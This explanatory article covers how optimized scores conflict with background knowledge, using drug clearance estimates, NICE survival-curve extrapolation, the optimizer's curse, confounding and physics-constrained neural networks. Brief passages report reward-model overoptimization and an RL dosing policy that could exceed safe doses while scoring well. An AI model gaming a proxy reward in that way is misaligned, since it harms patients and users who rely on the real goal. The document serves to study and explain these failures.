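# Formal optimization criteria and domain plausibility constraints in AI recommendations

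## What it means for the best-scoring answer to be implausible

Many AI systems make recommendations by scoring candidates, such as drug doses, equations for a physical process, statistical models or plans of action, and returning the one with the best score. The *objective* is the formula somebody chose in advance to calculate the score, such as how closely a model fits the data or how much reward a plan should earn. The *optimum* is the candidate that scores best. An optimum is implausible when it conflicts with *background knowledge*, which is what people who work in a field know about it apart from the data at hand (for instance, that a liver can process only the blood that reaches it). An implausible optimum can still be correct, because the knowledge may be out of date or somebody may have applied it to the wrong quantity. The hard part is usually deciding whether to trust the score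 or the knowledge.

### A drug that seems to leave the body too fast

Suppose a volunteer swallows a tablet and a nurse draws blood several times over the following day. Software fits a curve to the measured drug concentrations and estimates the drug's *clearance*, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. The estimate is 120 litres per hour (L/h), with a standard error of 40 L/h, which is roughly how far such an estimate tends to be from the true value.

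Doctors need to know a drug's clearance to set doses. Benet and Sodhi (2025) explain in *Simplifying Pharmacokinetics, Applying it to Drug and Dosage Form Development* that dosing decisions for most drugs are based on exposure, the area under the curve of concentration against time. Exposure equals the amount of drug that reaches the bloodstream divided by clearance, so if clearance is twice as high, the patient needs twice the dose for the same exposure.

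The liver does much of the clearing for many drugs, and it has a speed limit. In the standard "well-stirred" model, which the review *Interpretation of Non-Clinical Data for Prediction of Human Pharmacokinetic Parameters* sets out, liver clearance equals blood flow through the liver times the extraction ratio, the fraction of the drug that the liver removes in one pass. A fraction cannot exceed one, so liver clearance cannot exceed blood flow. With a flow of 90 L/h, a liver whose own capacity to remove the drug is also 90 L/h achieves a clearance of 45. Raise that capacity to 900 and clearance reaches 82; raise it to 9,000 and clearance reaches 89. At that point the liver is stripping out nearly everything that arrives, and blood flow sets the overall clearance, as Benet and Sodhi (2026) also describe in *Mathematical Modeling in Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics*. (Benet and Sodhi derive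 such relations by a new route that some leading scientists in the field do not accept, but the ceiling does not depend on that quarrel.)

The figure of 90 L/h is rounded. Benet and Sodhi use it in their 2025 tutorial. *The effect of metformin on the pharmacokinetics of rifampicin, isoniazid, and pyrazinamide* uses it for a standard 70 kg man and then scales it to the study's tuberculosis patients, who typically had less lean mass. The well-stirred review gives 20.7 mL/min/kg, or about 87 L/h for a 70 kg person, and *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of molibresib and its active metabolites*, about a cancer drug, assumes 100 L/h. The analyst in the example uses 90 L/h and assumes, without further checking, that a limit on the liver applies to a figure estimated from a tablet.

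The best-fitting clearance is therefore a third higher than the assumed ceiling. What should the software recommend?

### Three recommendations from the same blood samples

One option is to use only the data. The *likelihood* is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, used as a score for the model. (For continuous measurements it is a probability density, but the argument is the same.) In this example, the likelihood is a normal curve over the possible clearances, centred on 120 with a width of 40. A system that maximizes likelihood therefore recommends 120.

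A clearance of 90 has about 75% of the likelihood of 120, so the blood samples barely distinguish the two. Statisticians usually work with minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, where lower is better. On that scale the bell curve becomes a parabola, ((clearance − 120) / 40)² plus a constant, and its value at 90 is only 0.56 higher than at 120.

The same scale underlies the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), a popular score for choosing between models. AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better, so an extra parameter lowers the score only if it improves the fit by more than 2. Suppose the analyst compares a model that leaves clearance free with one that fixes it at 90. Fixing clearance worsens the fit by 0.56 but removes a parameter, so the fixed model's AIC is lower by 1.44. A model that fixes clearance at 150 has the same advantage,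 because 150 is as far from 120 as 90 is. The lower AIC is therefore not evidence for the limit set by liver blood flow, which the formula doesn't include. Analysts with few samples often prefer a corrected version, AICc, which *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ) of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Models* (2025) gives as AIC plus 2K(K + 1) / (N − K − 1), for K parameters and N data points. AICc penalizes extra parameters more heavily when data are scarce, but it doesn't account for physiology either.

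The analyst can instead impose a *hard constraint*, a rule that removes every candidate that breaks it, regardless of score. If the rule removes everything above 90, the system recommends 90, because the likelihood keeps rising up to that limit. The recommendation is just the analyst's ceiling, though a user could mistake it for a measurement. If the analyst had put the ceiling at 87 or 100, the system would have recommended that number instead.

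The remaining treatment uses an *informative prior*, a probability distribution stating, before anyone looks at the data, which values are likely. Say that experience with similar drugs suggests a normal prior with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. This prior gives clearances above 90 a probability of about 2%, which is small but not zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to produce the *posterior*, the distribution that combines both. When prior and likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of their means, and each weight is a precision, one divided by the square of the spread:

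- precision of the data: 1 / 40² = 0.000625
- precision of the prior: 1 / 20² = 0.0025
- posterior mean: (0.000625 × 120 + 0.0025 × 50) / (0.000625 + 0.0025) = 64

The prior is weighted four times as heavily as the data, so the answer moves four-fifths of the way from 120 down to 50. The posterior has a standard deviation of about 18 and gives a 7% chance that clearance exceeds 90.

A softer alternative to the hard constraint is a *penalty*, a term added to the objective that grows the further a candidate breaks a rule. For instance, the analyst could add ((clearance − 90) / 20)² to the parabola above for any clearance over 90, then minimize the sum. The minimum then falls at 96, a little over the ceiling. The analyst chooses the 20, and a smaller number would push the answer closer to 90.

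### The same estimate with better data

Now suppose more and better samples shrink the standard error from 40 to 10, while the estimate stays at 120. The precision of the data rises to 1 / 10² = 0.01, four times the precision of the prior, and the posterior mean becomes (0.01 × 120 + 0.0025 × 50) / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 106.

| Treatment | Recommended clearance, standard error 40 | Recommended clearance, standard error 10 |
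|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 120 L/h | 120 L/h |
| Hard ceiling at 90 | 90 L/h | 90 L/h |
| Penalty above 90 | 96 L/h | 114 L/h |
| Normal prior, mean 50, standard deviation 20 | 64 L/h | 106 L/h |

The recommendation has not changed with the hard constraint, but with the prior it has crossed the assumed ceiling, and the posterior probability of a clearance above 90 is now 96%.

Data can outweigh a normal prior but not a hard constraint, because the prior is multiplied by the likelihood. A normal prior gives every clearance some probability, however small, so a strong enough likelihood can outweigh a low prior probability (how strong depends on how narrow the prior is). A hard ceiling amounts to a prior that gives every clearance above 90 a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever the likelihood. If the standard error fell to 1, the estimate would be 119.8 with the normal prior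 and 90 with the ceiling.

With a standard error of 10, a clearance of 90 has about 1% of the likelihood of 120. The loss of fit from keeping clearance at 90 is now 9 on the log scale, up from 0.56 when the standard error was 40, and AIC favours the model with free clearance by 7. The molibresib modellers required an improvement of 6.63 on this scale, equivalent to a p-value below 0.01, before they preferred a model with one more parameter. By their rule, the data justify letting clearance move from 90 when the standard error is 10, but not when it is 40. The recommendation is 90 in both cases, so a user who sees only the recommendation can't tell which case applies.

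None of this makes the prior better than the ceiling, because the standard error accounts only for random scatter. If the laboratory had misreported its units, for example, a small standard error would pull the posterior strongly toward a wrong number, and a correct ceiling would prevent that.

### What three fields optimize

Physics-informed machine learning uses physical laws to train neural networks and similar models. *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A network takes a place and a time and returns a quantity such as temperature. Software computes the network's derivatives, substitutes them into the differential equation that governs the process, and squares the mismatch. It also computes squared errors for the boundary conditions and any measurements. Training minimizes a weighted sum of these errors, L = w₁L₁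 + w₂L₂ + …. The background knowledge, which includes symmetries, conservation laws and governing equations, is unusually explicit. Engineers can add it to the objective as penalties or build it into the network's structure as hard constraints. Because the objective is a sum, the predictions of the network with the lowest total can still violate a law slightly where doing so improves the fit to the measurements. When the equation contains an unknown coefficient, training can estimate that too, which is the clearance problem in another setting.

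In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. It learns a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action, and the objective is expected reward, the total that the policy would earn on average over many runs. This objective leaves out much of the background knowledge, such as how much strain a motor can take, which doses are safe, and what the designer intended when writing the reward. For example, a dosing policy might earn a point for every day a patient's drug level stays within a target range. Unless somebody adds the maximum safe dose to the reward or to the list of permitted actions, the policy can exceed it and still score well. *A proof of concept reinforcement learning based tool* applies reinforcement learning to the workflow of building drug models from patients' blood samples.

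Clinical modelling of drug levels mostly optimizes likelihood or a criterion built on it, such as AIC. The candidates are typically compartmental models, which treat the body as connected tanks with drug flowing between them. Modellers also draw on a good deal of background knowledge, including organ blood flows, the effect of body size, the route by which a drug leaves the body, and the results of earlier studies. They rarely choose a model by its score alone. The molibresib team accepted its final model based on the lowest stable value of the objective, the physiological plausibility of the parameter values, and several other checks. *Exposure-response relationship of sertraline in pediatric patients with anxiety disorders*, which had few samples per child, also weighed biological plausibility alongside AIC. *Population Pharmacokinetics* (2022), a nonbinding guidance for drug companies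 from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises modellers to compare their estimates with previous analyses and to check that the values are physiologically plausible.

*Generating and Modeling Virtual Patient Data from Published Population Pharmacokinetic Analyses* describes some of the clearance values in published models of the antibiotic vancomycin as biologically implausible. It compares them with kidney function. The kidneys remove most of the drug, so a patient who clears creatinine, a waste product doctors use to gauge kidney function, at 50 millilitres per minute (3 L/h) should clear vancomycin at about the same rate.

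Users can also let an AI system select the model and supply only the criterion. *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) includes a test prompt written in the style of an experienced drug modeller. The user lists six candidate models and asks for at least five random starting points per fit, selection by AIC, and a check that the data can determine the parameters, but sets no limits on the parameter values. The system chose the structure that had generated the data, with parameter errors that averaged 15% and reached 34%. So a formal criterion can select the right model without a plausibility check, at least when that model is on the list.

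### Two ways to be wrong

When the best-scoring answer conflicts with background knowledge, a system can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one.

In the clearance example, if the true clearance is 60, dosing for 120 gives the patient twice the intended exposure. If the true clearance is 120, dosing for 90 delivers three-quarters of the intended exposure, and dosing for 64 delivers just over half. Which error does more harm depends on the drug. Too much of a chemotherapy agent can poison the patient, and too little of an antibiotic can fail to cure an infection. The hard ceiling of 90 prevents dosing for 120 whether or not that estimate is correct. The prior allows both errors, and the balance between them shifts as data accumulate.

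A real patient's true clearance is unknown, so researchers often count these mistakes on simulated data, where they set the right answer themselves. Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues (2026), in *APOD*, did this with an AI agent built on a language model. The agent proposes drug and tumour-growth models, passes them to standard software for fitting, and then judges each one on its fit, its plausibility, and whether the data can determine its parameters. Across fifteen simulated data sets, it chose the right structure in 96% of runs. The success rate fell to 88% when the researchers had the same language model keep whichever candidate had the lowest BICc, a relative of AIC whose penalty per parameter grows with the amount of data.

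That gap doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility checks, because the researchers also removed most of the other diagnostics and the instructions to reason about them. Selection on BICc alone also did better for one simulated drug, which was given intravenously and removed by a process that saturates at high concentrations. It found the right two-compartment structure in all five runs, while the full agent found it in eight of ten. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

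## Why a good fit can point to a wrong answer

In the clearance example, the best-fitting value was doubtful because a few noisy blood samples could barely distinguish 120 L/h from 90, and better samples would have helped. In other cases, more data of the same kind helps little or not at all. The candidates may differ only where nobody has data, or the top candidate may have scored best by chance. The model may attribute a good outcome to the wrong cause, or the score may measure something other than what the user wants.

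### Curves that agree until the data run out

Some of the best-documented cases come from drug reviews by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new treatments the National Health Service in England pays for. A company submits a model of its drug's costs and benefits over patients' lifetimes, an independent group reviews it, and a NICE committee decides. For a drug that extends life, the benefit depends heavily on average survival, which is the area under a curve showing the fraction of patients still alive at each time.

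Trials usually end long before that curve reaches zero. Gallacher, Auguste and Connock, in *How do pharmaceutical companies model survival of cancer patients?*, reviewed 28 cancer appraisals that NICE published in 2017. The companies' models covered 31 years on average, but the longest follow-up in the main trials averaged 3.1 years, so the rest of the curve had to come from a formula.

Analysts usually fit several standard models to the trial data and choose one. Each model limits the shape of the *hazard*, which is a surviving patient's risk of dying at a given moment. The exponential model keeps the hazard constant. Weibull and Gompertz models let it either rise or fall steadily. Log-normal and log-logistic models let it rise and then fall, which leaves a long tail of survivors. The generalised gamma model has an extra parameter and can take any of these shapes.

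Suppose 71% of patients are alive after one year and 50% after two. An exponential curve and a log-logistic curve can both pass through those points and stay within two percentage points of each other throughout the two years. At ten years, 3% of patients are alive on the exponential curve and 11% on the log-logistic curve. Average survival over 30 years is 2.9 years on the exponential curve and 4.4 years on the log-logistic curve.

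In *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, Latimer and Adler (2022) fitted six standard models to one simulated trial. All six seem to fit the observed period well, but the largest estimate of the drug's benefit is three times the smallest.

| Model | Average survival, new drug (days) | Average survival, control (days) | Gain (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 484 | 302 | 182 |
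| Log-normal | 516 | 354 | 162 |
| Log-logistic | 478 | 341 | 137 |
| Generalised gamma | 329 | 238 | 91 |
| Weibull | 321 | 233 | 88 |
| Gompertz | 276 | 215 | 61 |

Analysts commonly choose between such curves using AIC or the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC). BIC replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 6.2 for a trial of 500 patients, so it favours simpler models. Neither score reflects what happens after the trial ends, and that period can account for most of the answer.

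### How often the scores find the right curve

Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard, in *Extrapolating parametric survival models in health technology assessment*, used simulated patients to test how accurately survival models extrapolate. They took four drug trials that had been central to NICE appraisals and fitted an exponential, a Weibull and a generalised gamma curve to each. This gave twelve scenarios in which they knew the true curve. For each scenario they generated 10,000 data sets, cut them off as the real trial had been cut off, and fitted eight models to each. They then compared each model's estimate of average survival up to the original appraisal's time limit with the true value.

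The table gives their results for two of the trials. One tested pembrolizumab for cancer of the urinary tract, and most of its patients had got worse or died by the end. The other tested pertuzumab for early breast cancer, and only 7% of its patients had relapsed or died. The last three columns show how often the estimate fell within 10% of the truth.

| Trial and true curve | Lowest AIC belonged to the true family | Within 10%, using lowest AIC | Within 10%, using lowest BIC | Within 10%, using the true family every time |
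|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab, exponential | 71% | 77% | 84% | 86% |
| Pembrolizumab, Weibull | 34% | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Pembrolizumab, generalised gamma | 94% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Pertuzumab, exponential | 65% | 67% | 93% | 99% |
| Pertuzumab, Weibull | 7% | 23% | 25% | 60% |
| Pertuzumab, generalised gamma | 5% | 18% | 15% | 20% |

In the pertuzumab trial, where the true distribution was Weibull, so few patients had relapsed that AIC almost never identified the right family. In the pembrolizumab trial, where the true distribution was generalised gamma, AIC identified the right family 94% of the time, but the estimates were still poor. The true average was 12.0 months, and a tenth of the estimates fell below 7.7 or above 19.9 months. The trial was too short to estimate the parameters that control the tail precisely. Drug-concentration models have the same problem when there are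 few samples.

A wrong model can even give more accurate estimates than the right one. In the last row, always using the true family put 20% of estimates within the 10% band, while using the plain gamma model put 65% there. The two curves had nearly the same shape, and the gamma model, with one fewer parameter, was less prone to fitting noise.

When the researchers instead followed every simulated patient until the event, choosing a model by AIC, BIC or likelihood alone gave nearly identical, unbiased estimates. So the scores work well when the data cover the whole period of interest. Real appraisals are probably harder than these simulations, in which the true family was always among the candidates and all the patients in a scenario followed one curve.

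### What a plausibility check adds

Guidance written for NICE has long asked for more than a good score. Latimer (2011), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, recommends that analysts fit a range of models, compare them with the trial data by eye and by AIC or BIC, and examine how the hazard changes over time. They should then justify the part of the curve beyond the trial using longer studies, patient registries, biology or clinical opinion. If a registry puts five-year survival at 10%, for instance, a model that predicts 0% or 40% may be unsuitable. Latimer considers this second step even more important than the statistical comparison. It is also harder, because long-term records usually exist only for the old treatment. (The document advises companies and reviewers but is not formal NICE policy.)

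Companies have followed the statistical part of this advice more closely than the rest. *A review of survival analysis methods used in NICE technology appraisals* (Bell Gorrod, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) found that companies compared models by AIC or BIC in 86% of 58 cancer appraisals, but checked the extrapolated survival curve against outside data in only 40% and against clinical opinion in 48%. Independent reviewers criticized the extrapolation in 71% of the appraisals.

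Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2021), in *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging*, went back to their simulations and discarded every model whose estimate was too far from the truth, using limits of 50%, 25% and 15%. A real reviewer doesn't know the truth, so this is close to the best that a plausibility check could do.

The 50% limit barely changed how often the final estimate was within 10% of the truth, because AIC and BIC had rarely selected the curves it excluded. The 25% limit helped more, but in the two hardest scenarios the best method of choosing a single model still came within 10% of the truth only 34% and 39% of the time. Averaging all the remaining models with equal weight raised those figures to 69% and 45%. The average had the lowest mean squared error in nine of the twelve scenarios.

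Weighting models by BIC instead of equally can again make the result depend almost entirely on fit to the trial period, the same criterion that led to the wrong answer. Under the usual formula, a model that leads a single rival by 5 BIC points gets 92% of the weight. However, equal weighting did worse in some scenarios where the true model was exponential and BIC had already selected it.

How well averaging works also depends on the screen. When Gallacher and colleagues centred the 25% limit on a value 10% away from the truth, averaging still matched or beat the best single choice in the Weibull and generalised gamma scenarios, but it did worse in the exponential ones. A screen can also exclude every model, as the 25% limit did in about a quarter of the pembrolizumab runs when the true distribution was generalised gamma.

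### Who decides what is plausible

One objection to relying on plausibility is that the company selling the drug judges it first, and a curve with more long-term survivors usually makes the drug look like better value. Companies also often convene the panels of doctors who comment on the curves. A company can therefore pick the curve it likes, show it to a friendly panel and report that clinicians found it plausible.

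Past appraisals give some support to this worry. All 28 submissions in the 2017 review said that they had considered both fit and plausibility, yet the independent reviewers clearly agreed with the company's choice of curve in only nine. Gallacher and colleagues suspect that some companies give more weight to the resulting cost-effectiveness figure than to the uncertainty. In 45 appraisals covered by *Current Trends in Survival Extrapolation Methods*, the company and the reviewers wanted different approaches, and the committee, which makes the final decision, sided with the reviewers in 25 and with the company in 12.

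Sometimes a committee can check a model's plausibility against the trial results. Latimer and Adler describe the appraisal of tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia. The company's preferred model assumed that some patients were cured, but its estimate of the cured fraction was higher than the proportion of trial patients who had remained alive and relapse-free. The committee therefore preferred a model with a lower estimate.

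Where no such check exists, *structured expert elicitation* makes the doctors' judgment harder to influence. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do it for survival curves. The organizers recruit at least three experts, preferably people who haven't seen any extrapolated curves, and train them to express uncertainty as probabilities. They give the experts a dossier with the trial results and general-population death rates, but no extrapolations.

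Each expert then works alone. For a chosen time, such as ten years, the expert names a survival percentage that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and then the lower and upper quartiles. After all of them have answered, the experts compare answers and discuss what might raise or lower the hazard in later years. The final report includes the anonymous individual answers, the combined distribution, and the experts' names and conflicts of interest. If several curves are consistent with both the data and the experts, the company should present cost-effectiveness results for each.

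The order of these steps matters because of anchoring. People who see a number first tend to adjust too little away from it, so a doctor who has already seen the company's curve may adjust it only slightly. In most of the 35 recent cancer appraisals that Oakley and colleagues examined, companies consulted doctors informally, typically by showing them curves or predictions and asking whether they looked plausible. Only four appraisals used structured elicitation.

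Under the new procedure, the sponsoring company still runs the exercise and recruits the experts, but it now leaves a record that reviewers can challenge. Few companies have used it so far. *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals* (Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues) reviewed NICE's appraisals from March 2025 to May 2026 and found 47 where long-term survival was a major point of discussion. Four used structured elicitation, and in two others the committee counted its absence as a weakness. *Has the Introduction of NICE TSD26 Meaningfully Reduced Decision Uncertainty* (Dean, Thackray and Reading) found one appraisal that explicitly followed TSD26. The reviewers accepted three of the company's four curves in that appraisal, but the trial already had long follow-up, so it was an easy test.

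Experts can also be wrong in ways that hurt the sponsor. Beale, Freeman and Porteous, in *Why TSD26 Matters*, compared doctors' estimates with later trial results. The estimates missed by more than 5% at 13 of 26 time points, and 12 of the 13 were too low. The sample is small, covering nine appraisals, and an underestimate for the older treatment helps the sponsor. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that clinical opinion mainly favors new drugs.

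This problem shows up when candidate curves have similar scores but very different predictions. For pembrolizumab in oesophageal cancer, the NICE committee considered four approaches credible. Latimer and Adler report that the estimated gain ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are), and that the cost per quality-adjusted year gained was twice as high under the least optimistic approach as under the most optimistic. Software that returns only the top-ranked curve hides this spread. If only one family of curves fits, as with the generalised gamma above, the analyst can instead refit it to random resamples of the patients and check whether the long-term estimate varies widely.

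### The luck of the winner

Smith and Winkler (2006) describe a different problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose somebody estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

Suppose ten drugs each lower blood pressure by exactly 10 points, and each is tested in a separate trial with a standard error of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the ten results will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true effect, so the winning drug will appear to lower blood pressure by 13.1 points. With 100 such drugs, the excess is 2.51 standard errors and the best result averages 15.0 points. The excess comes entirely from picking the maximum, not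 from a mistake in any of the trials.

The excess is smaller when one drug really is much better than the others, since it can score highest without luck. It is also smaller when the candidates share their errors. Models fitted to the same patients share much of their noise, and noise that raises every score equally doesn't change which model scores highest.

The curse most affects the options that people know least about. Suppose nine of the ten drugs have a standard error of 2, but the tenth has been tried on only a few patients and has a standard error of 10. All ten are still equally good, but the tenth will come first about 38% of the time, and when it does, its result will often be far better than the others. A wide search tends to return strange answers partly because unusual candidates often have little data behind them, so their scores vary more.

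Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing, as in the clearance example. If drugs of this type lower blood pressure by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, then a result of 13.1 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 11.5. A result of 25 with a standard error of 10 shrinks to 10.6, so the drug with the higher original result now ranks lower. If all the standard errors were equal, shrinking would lower the winner's estimate without changing the ranking.

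A good fit is suspect if the winner's score falls on held-out data, meaning data kept back from the fitting. The fall should be larger when the search covered more candidates. The held-out data must play no part in choosing the winner. If an AI system tries 500 equations and returns the one that does best on the held-out data, that score is also the highest of 500, and only fresh data can give a fair estimate.

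### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

Testing a model on held-out data can't expose every error. *Confounding* occurs when a variable the model leaves out varies along with one it includes, so that the model attributes the omitted variable's effect to the included one. If the two variables vary together in the same way in the held-out data, the model will pass the test.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

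Another of the models, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

In a made-up example, 15% of asthma patients would die without intensive care and 5% die with it, while 10% of other patients die. If the asthma patients in the data all received intensive care, a model trained only on asthma status and deaths will correctly learn rates of 5% and 10%. A hospital that uses those rates to decide whom to send home will choose the asthma patients first, raising their risk of death to 15%. The model estimates risk under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know the risk for patients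 who don't receive that care.

More patients from the same hospitals would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The conclusion was suspect because the effect contradicted medical knowledge and a treatment decision depended on the same factor. Catching the error also required a model in which people could see the effect. The neural network had probably absorbed the same pattern, since it had learned from the same patients, but nobody could read it there. The researchers decided against using the network on patients, partly because it might contain other such patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

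Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows each factor's contribution as a graph and is nearly as accurate as the best opaque methods. The asthma effect appeared again, but an expert can delete the asthma term from such a model or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The edited model would fit the historical records slightly worse, since asthma patients did die less often in them, but it would be safer for deciding whom to send home.

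### When the score stands in for the goal

A score can also be accurate and unaffected by luck or confounding, yet still measure the wrong thing. Most objectives are *proxies*, measurable quantities that usually correlate with what people want. AIC is a proxy in the drug appraisals because it measures fit to a few years of data, while the committee wants to know about lifetime survival.

A proxy that works well for ordinary candidates can fail for the best-scoring one. Suppose each plan's score is the sum of its real benefit and an irrelevant part, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 plans will on average score 2.2 above the mean, but only half of that is benefit, so the score overstates the benefit by 1.1. The best of 100 will score 3.5 above the mean, and the overstatement grows to 1.8. Searching more plans finds one with more real benefit, but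 also more of the irrelevant part. The arithmetic is the same as for the optimizer's curse, but here measuring the winner again won't correct the overstatement, because the irrelevant part is a stable feature of the plan.

In that example, the benefit still rises with a harder search, just more slowly than the score. The benefit can also fall if raising the score eventually does harm. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks a tumour by 10 units for each unit of dose, and its side effects do harm equal to the square of the dose. The net benefit is the shrinkage minus the harm. At a dose of 2, the tumour score is 20 and the net benefit is 16. At 5, the score is 50 and the net benefit reaches its maximum of 25. At 10, the score is 100 and the net benefit is zero. A system that maximizes tumour shrinkage will choose the highest dose allowed.

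After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of two of these drugs against a placebo. The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment was a success in all of them if suppression is the proxy for survival. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

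Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of stronger optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model to stand in for human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' ratings kept rising, while the large model's rating of the same answers rose at first and then fell. This is one reason developers often limit how far such training can move a model from a reference policy.

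A proxy is failing when its score keeps improving while a separate measure of the real goal levels off or gets worse. Detecting this requires measuring the real goal at least occasionally, as the heart trial did by counting deaths, but the proxy is usually there because such measurement is slow or expensive. It is easier to notice an optimum at the edge of the permitted range, like the highest allowed dose in the cancer example, which suggests that nothing in the objective counted against going further.

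## Hard constraints that remove forbidden answers

A hard constraint guarantees that the recommended answer obeys a particular rule. This is easy when the answer is a single number, such as the clearance in the earlier example, because the software can search no higher than 90. It is harder when a neural network produces the answer, because training adjusts the network's weights, and nobody can list the combinations of weights that would lead to a forbidden output. Engineers therefore either design the network so that its output obeys the rule whatever the weights are, or correct each output afterward.

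### Building the rule into the formula

Suppose a network predicts the steady temperature along a metal rod 1 metre long, with one end at 20°C and the other at 80°C. The temperatures at the ends are *boundary conditions*, meaning values that the answer must take at the edge of the region. Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving*, enforce such conditions by writing the prediction as u = h + m·v. Here v is the network's raw output, h is any function with the right values at the ends, and m is a function that is zero at the ends and positive in between. If x is the distance from the cool end, the engineer can choose h = 20 + 60x and m = x(1 − x), which gives:

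u(x) = 20 + 60x + x(1 − x) · v(x)

The last term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the prediction is 20 at x = 0 and 80 at x = 1, whatever v is. Training can therefore change v freely, and the objective no longer needs a term for errors at those two points.

In the middle of the rod, the prediction is 50 + 0.25v, so the network can still produce any temperature there. If v is 1,000, the prediction is 300°C, which is impossible for a rod that gets all its heat from its ends. The formula guarantees correct temperatures only at the ends. Elsewhere, accuracy usually depends on a physics-informed objective like the one described earlier, which penalizes violations of the heat equation.

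A similar trick works for quantities that repeat, such as the temperature around a ring. The network takes the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead of the angle itself. Both return to their starting values after a full turn, so the prediction must too.

The choice of h can also spoil a test of the method. In one experiment, Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues solved Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, and used the exact solution as h. They also initialized the network's last layer to zero, so training began at the right answer. The very low final error is therefore weak evidence that the method finds accurate solutions.

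### Moving an output to the nearest permitted one

Suppose 10 kg of water per minute flows into a junction and leaves through two pipes. A network predicts flows of y₁ = 7 and y₂ = 5, which add up to 12. *Projection* replaces them with the closest pair that adds up to 10. To find that pair, the software looks for the point where all the derivatives of this expression are zero:

½(y₁ − 7)² + ½(y₂ − 5)² + λ(y₁ + y₂ − 10)

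The extra unknown λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which brings the rule into the calculation. The derivatives for the two flows give y₁ = 7 − λ and y₂ = 5 − λ. The flows must total 10, so 12 − 2λ = 10 and λ = 1. The corrected flows are 6 and 4.

If the true flows are 7 and 3, projection has made the estimate worse for one pipe and better for the other, and the sum of squared errors falls from 4 to 2. When a rule is linear and the true values obey it, projecting an output never increases this sum.

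Flows also can't be negative. If the network predicts 14 and 1, subtracting the same amount from each to bring the total to 10 gives 11.5 and −1.5, so the closest permitted pair is 10 and 0. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* are equations and inequalities that describe solutions like this one. Each limit gets its own multiplier, which is zero unless the answer lies exactly on that limit.

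*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) presents KKT-HardNet, a neural network whose last layer is a projection. For linear equations like the one for the junction, the layer uses an exact formula. For other rules, it improves its answer step by step and can end at a permitted answer that isn't the closest one. Training uses the error of the corrected answer, so the weights adapt to the projection.

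*DAE-HardNet* (Golder, Roy and Hasan, 2025) extends the method to differential equations, which are rules about rates of change. A network's outputs determine its derivatives, so the software can't correct the derivatives separately. DAE-HardNet instead treats the derivatives as extra unknowns, ties them to nearby outputs with a standard approximation (a Taylor expansion), and projects outputs and derivatives together. An extra term in the objective then pulls the network's actual derivatives toward the projected ones.

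The guarantee covers only the projected derivatives. In one test with 100 data points, these violated the equations by less than one millionth on average. But on held-out points, the network's actual derivatives differed from the projected ones by about 2.5 (root mean square). With 1,000 data points, the difference was about 0.02. A near-zero violation in the paper's tables therefore doesn't mean that the predicted curve obeys the equations.

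Projection also slows training. Golder and colleagues suggest leaving it out once training has finished, because by then the corrections are often tiny. That would save time but remove the guarantee, which matters most for inputs unlike the training data.

### What happens to accuracy

Iftakher and colleagues compared KKT-HardNet with an ordinary network and one with a penalty for breaking the rules. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out data.

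| Task | No rule | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up curve, one nonlinear rule | 123.5 | 606.6 | 75.9 |
| Made-up surface, one rule linear in the outputs | 12.5 | 100.4 | 7.9 |
| Distillation column, four rules | 0.00019 | 0.00065 | 0.00015 |
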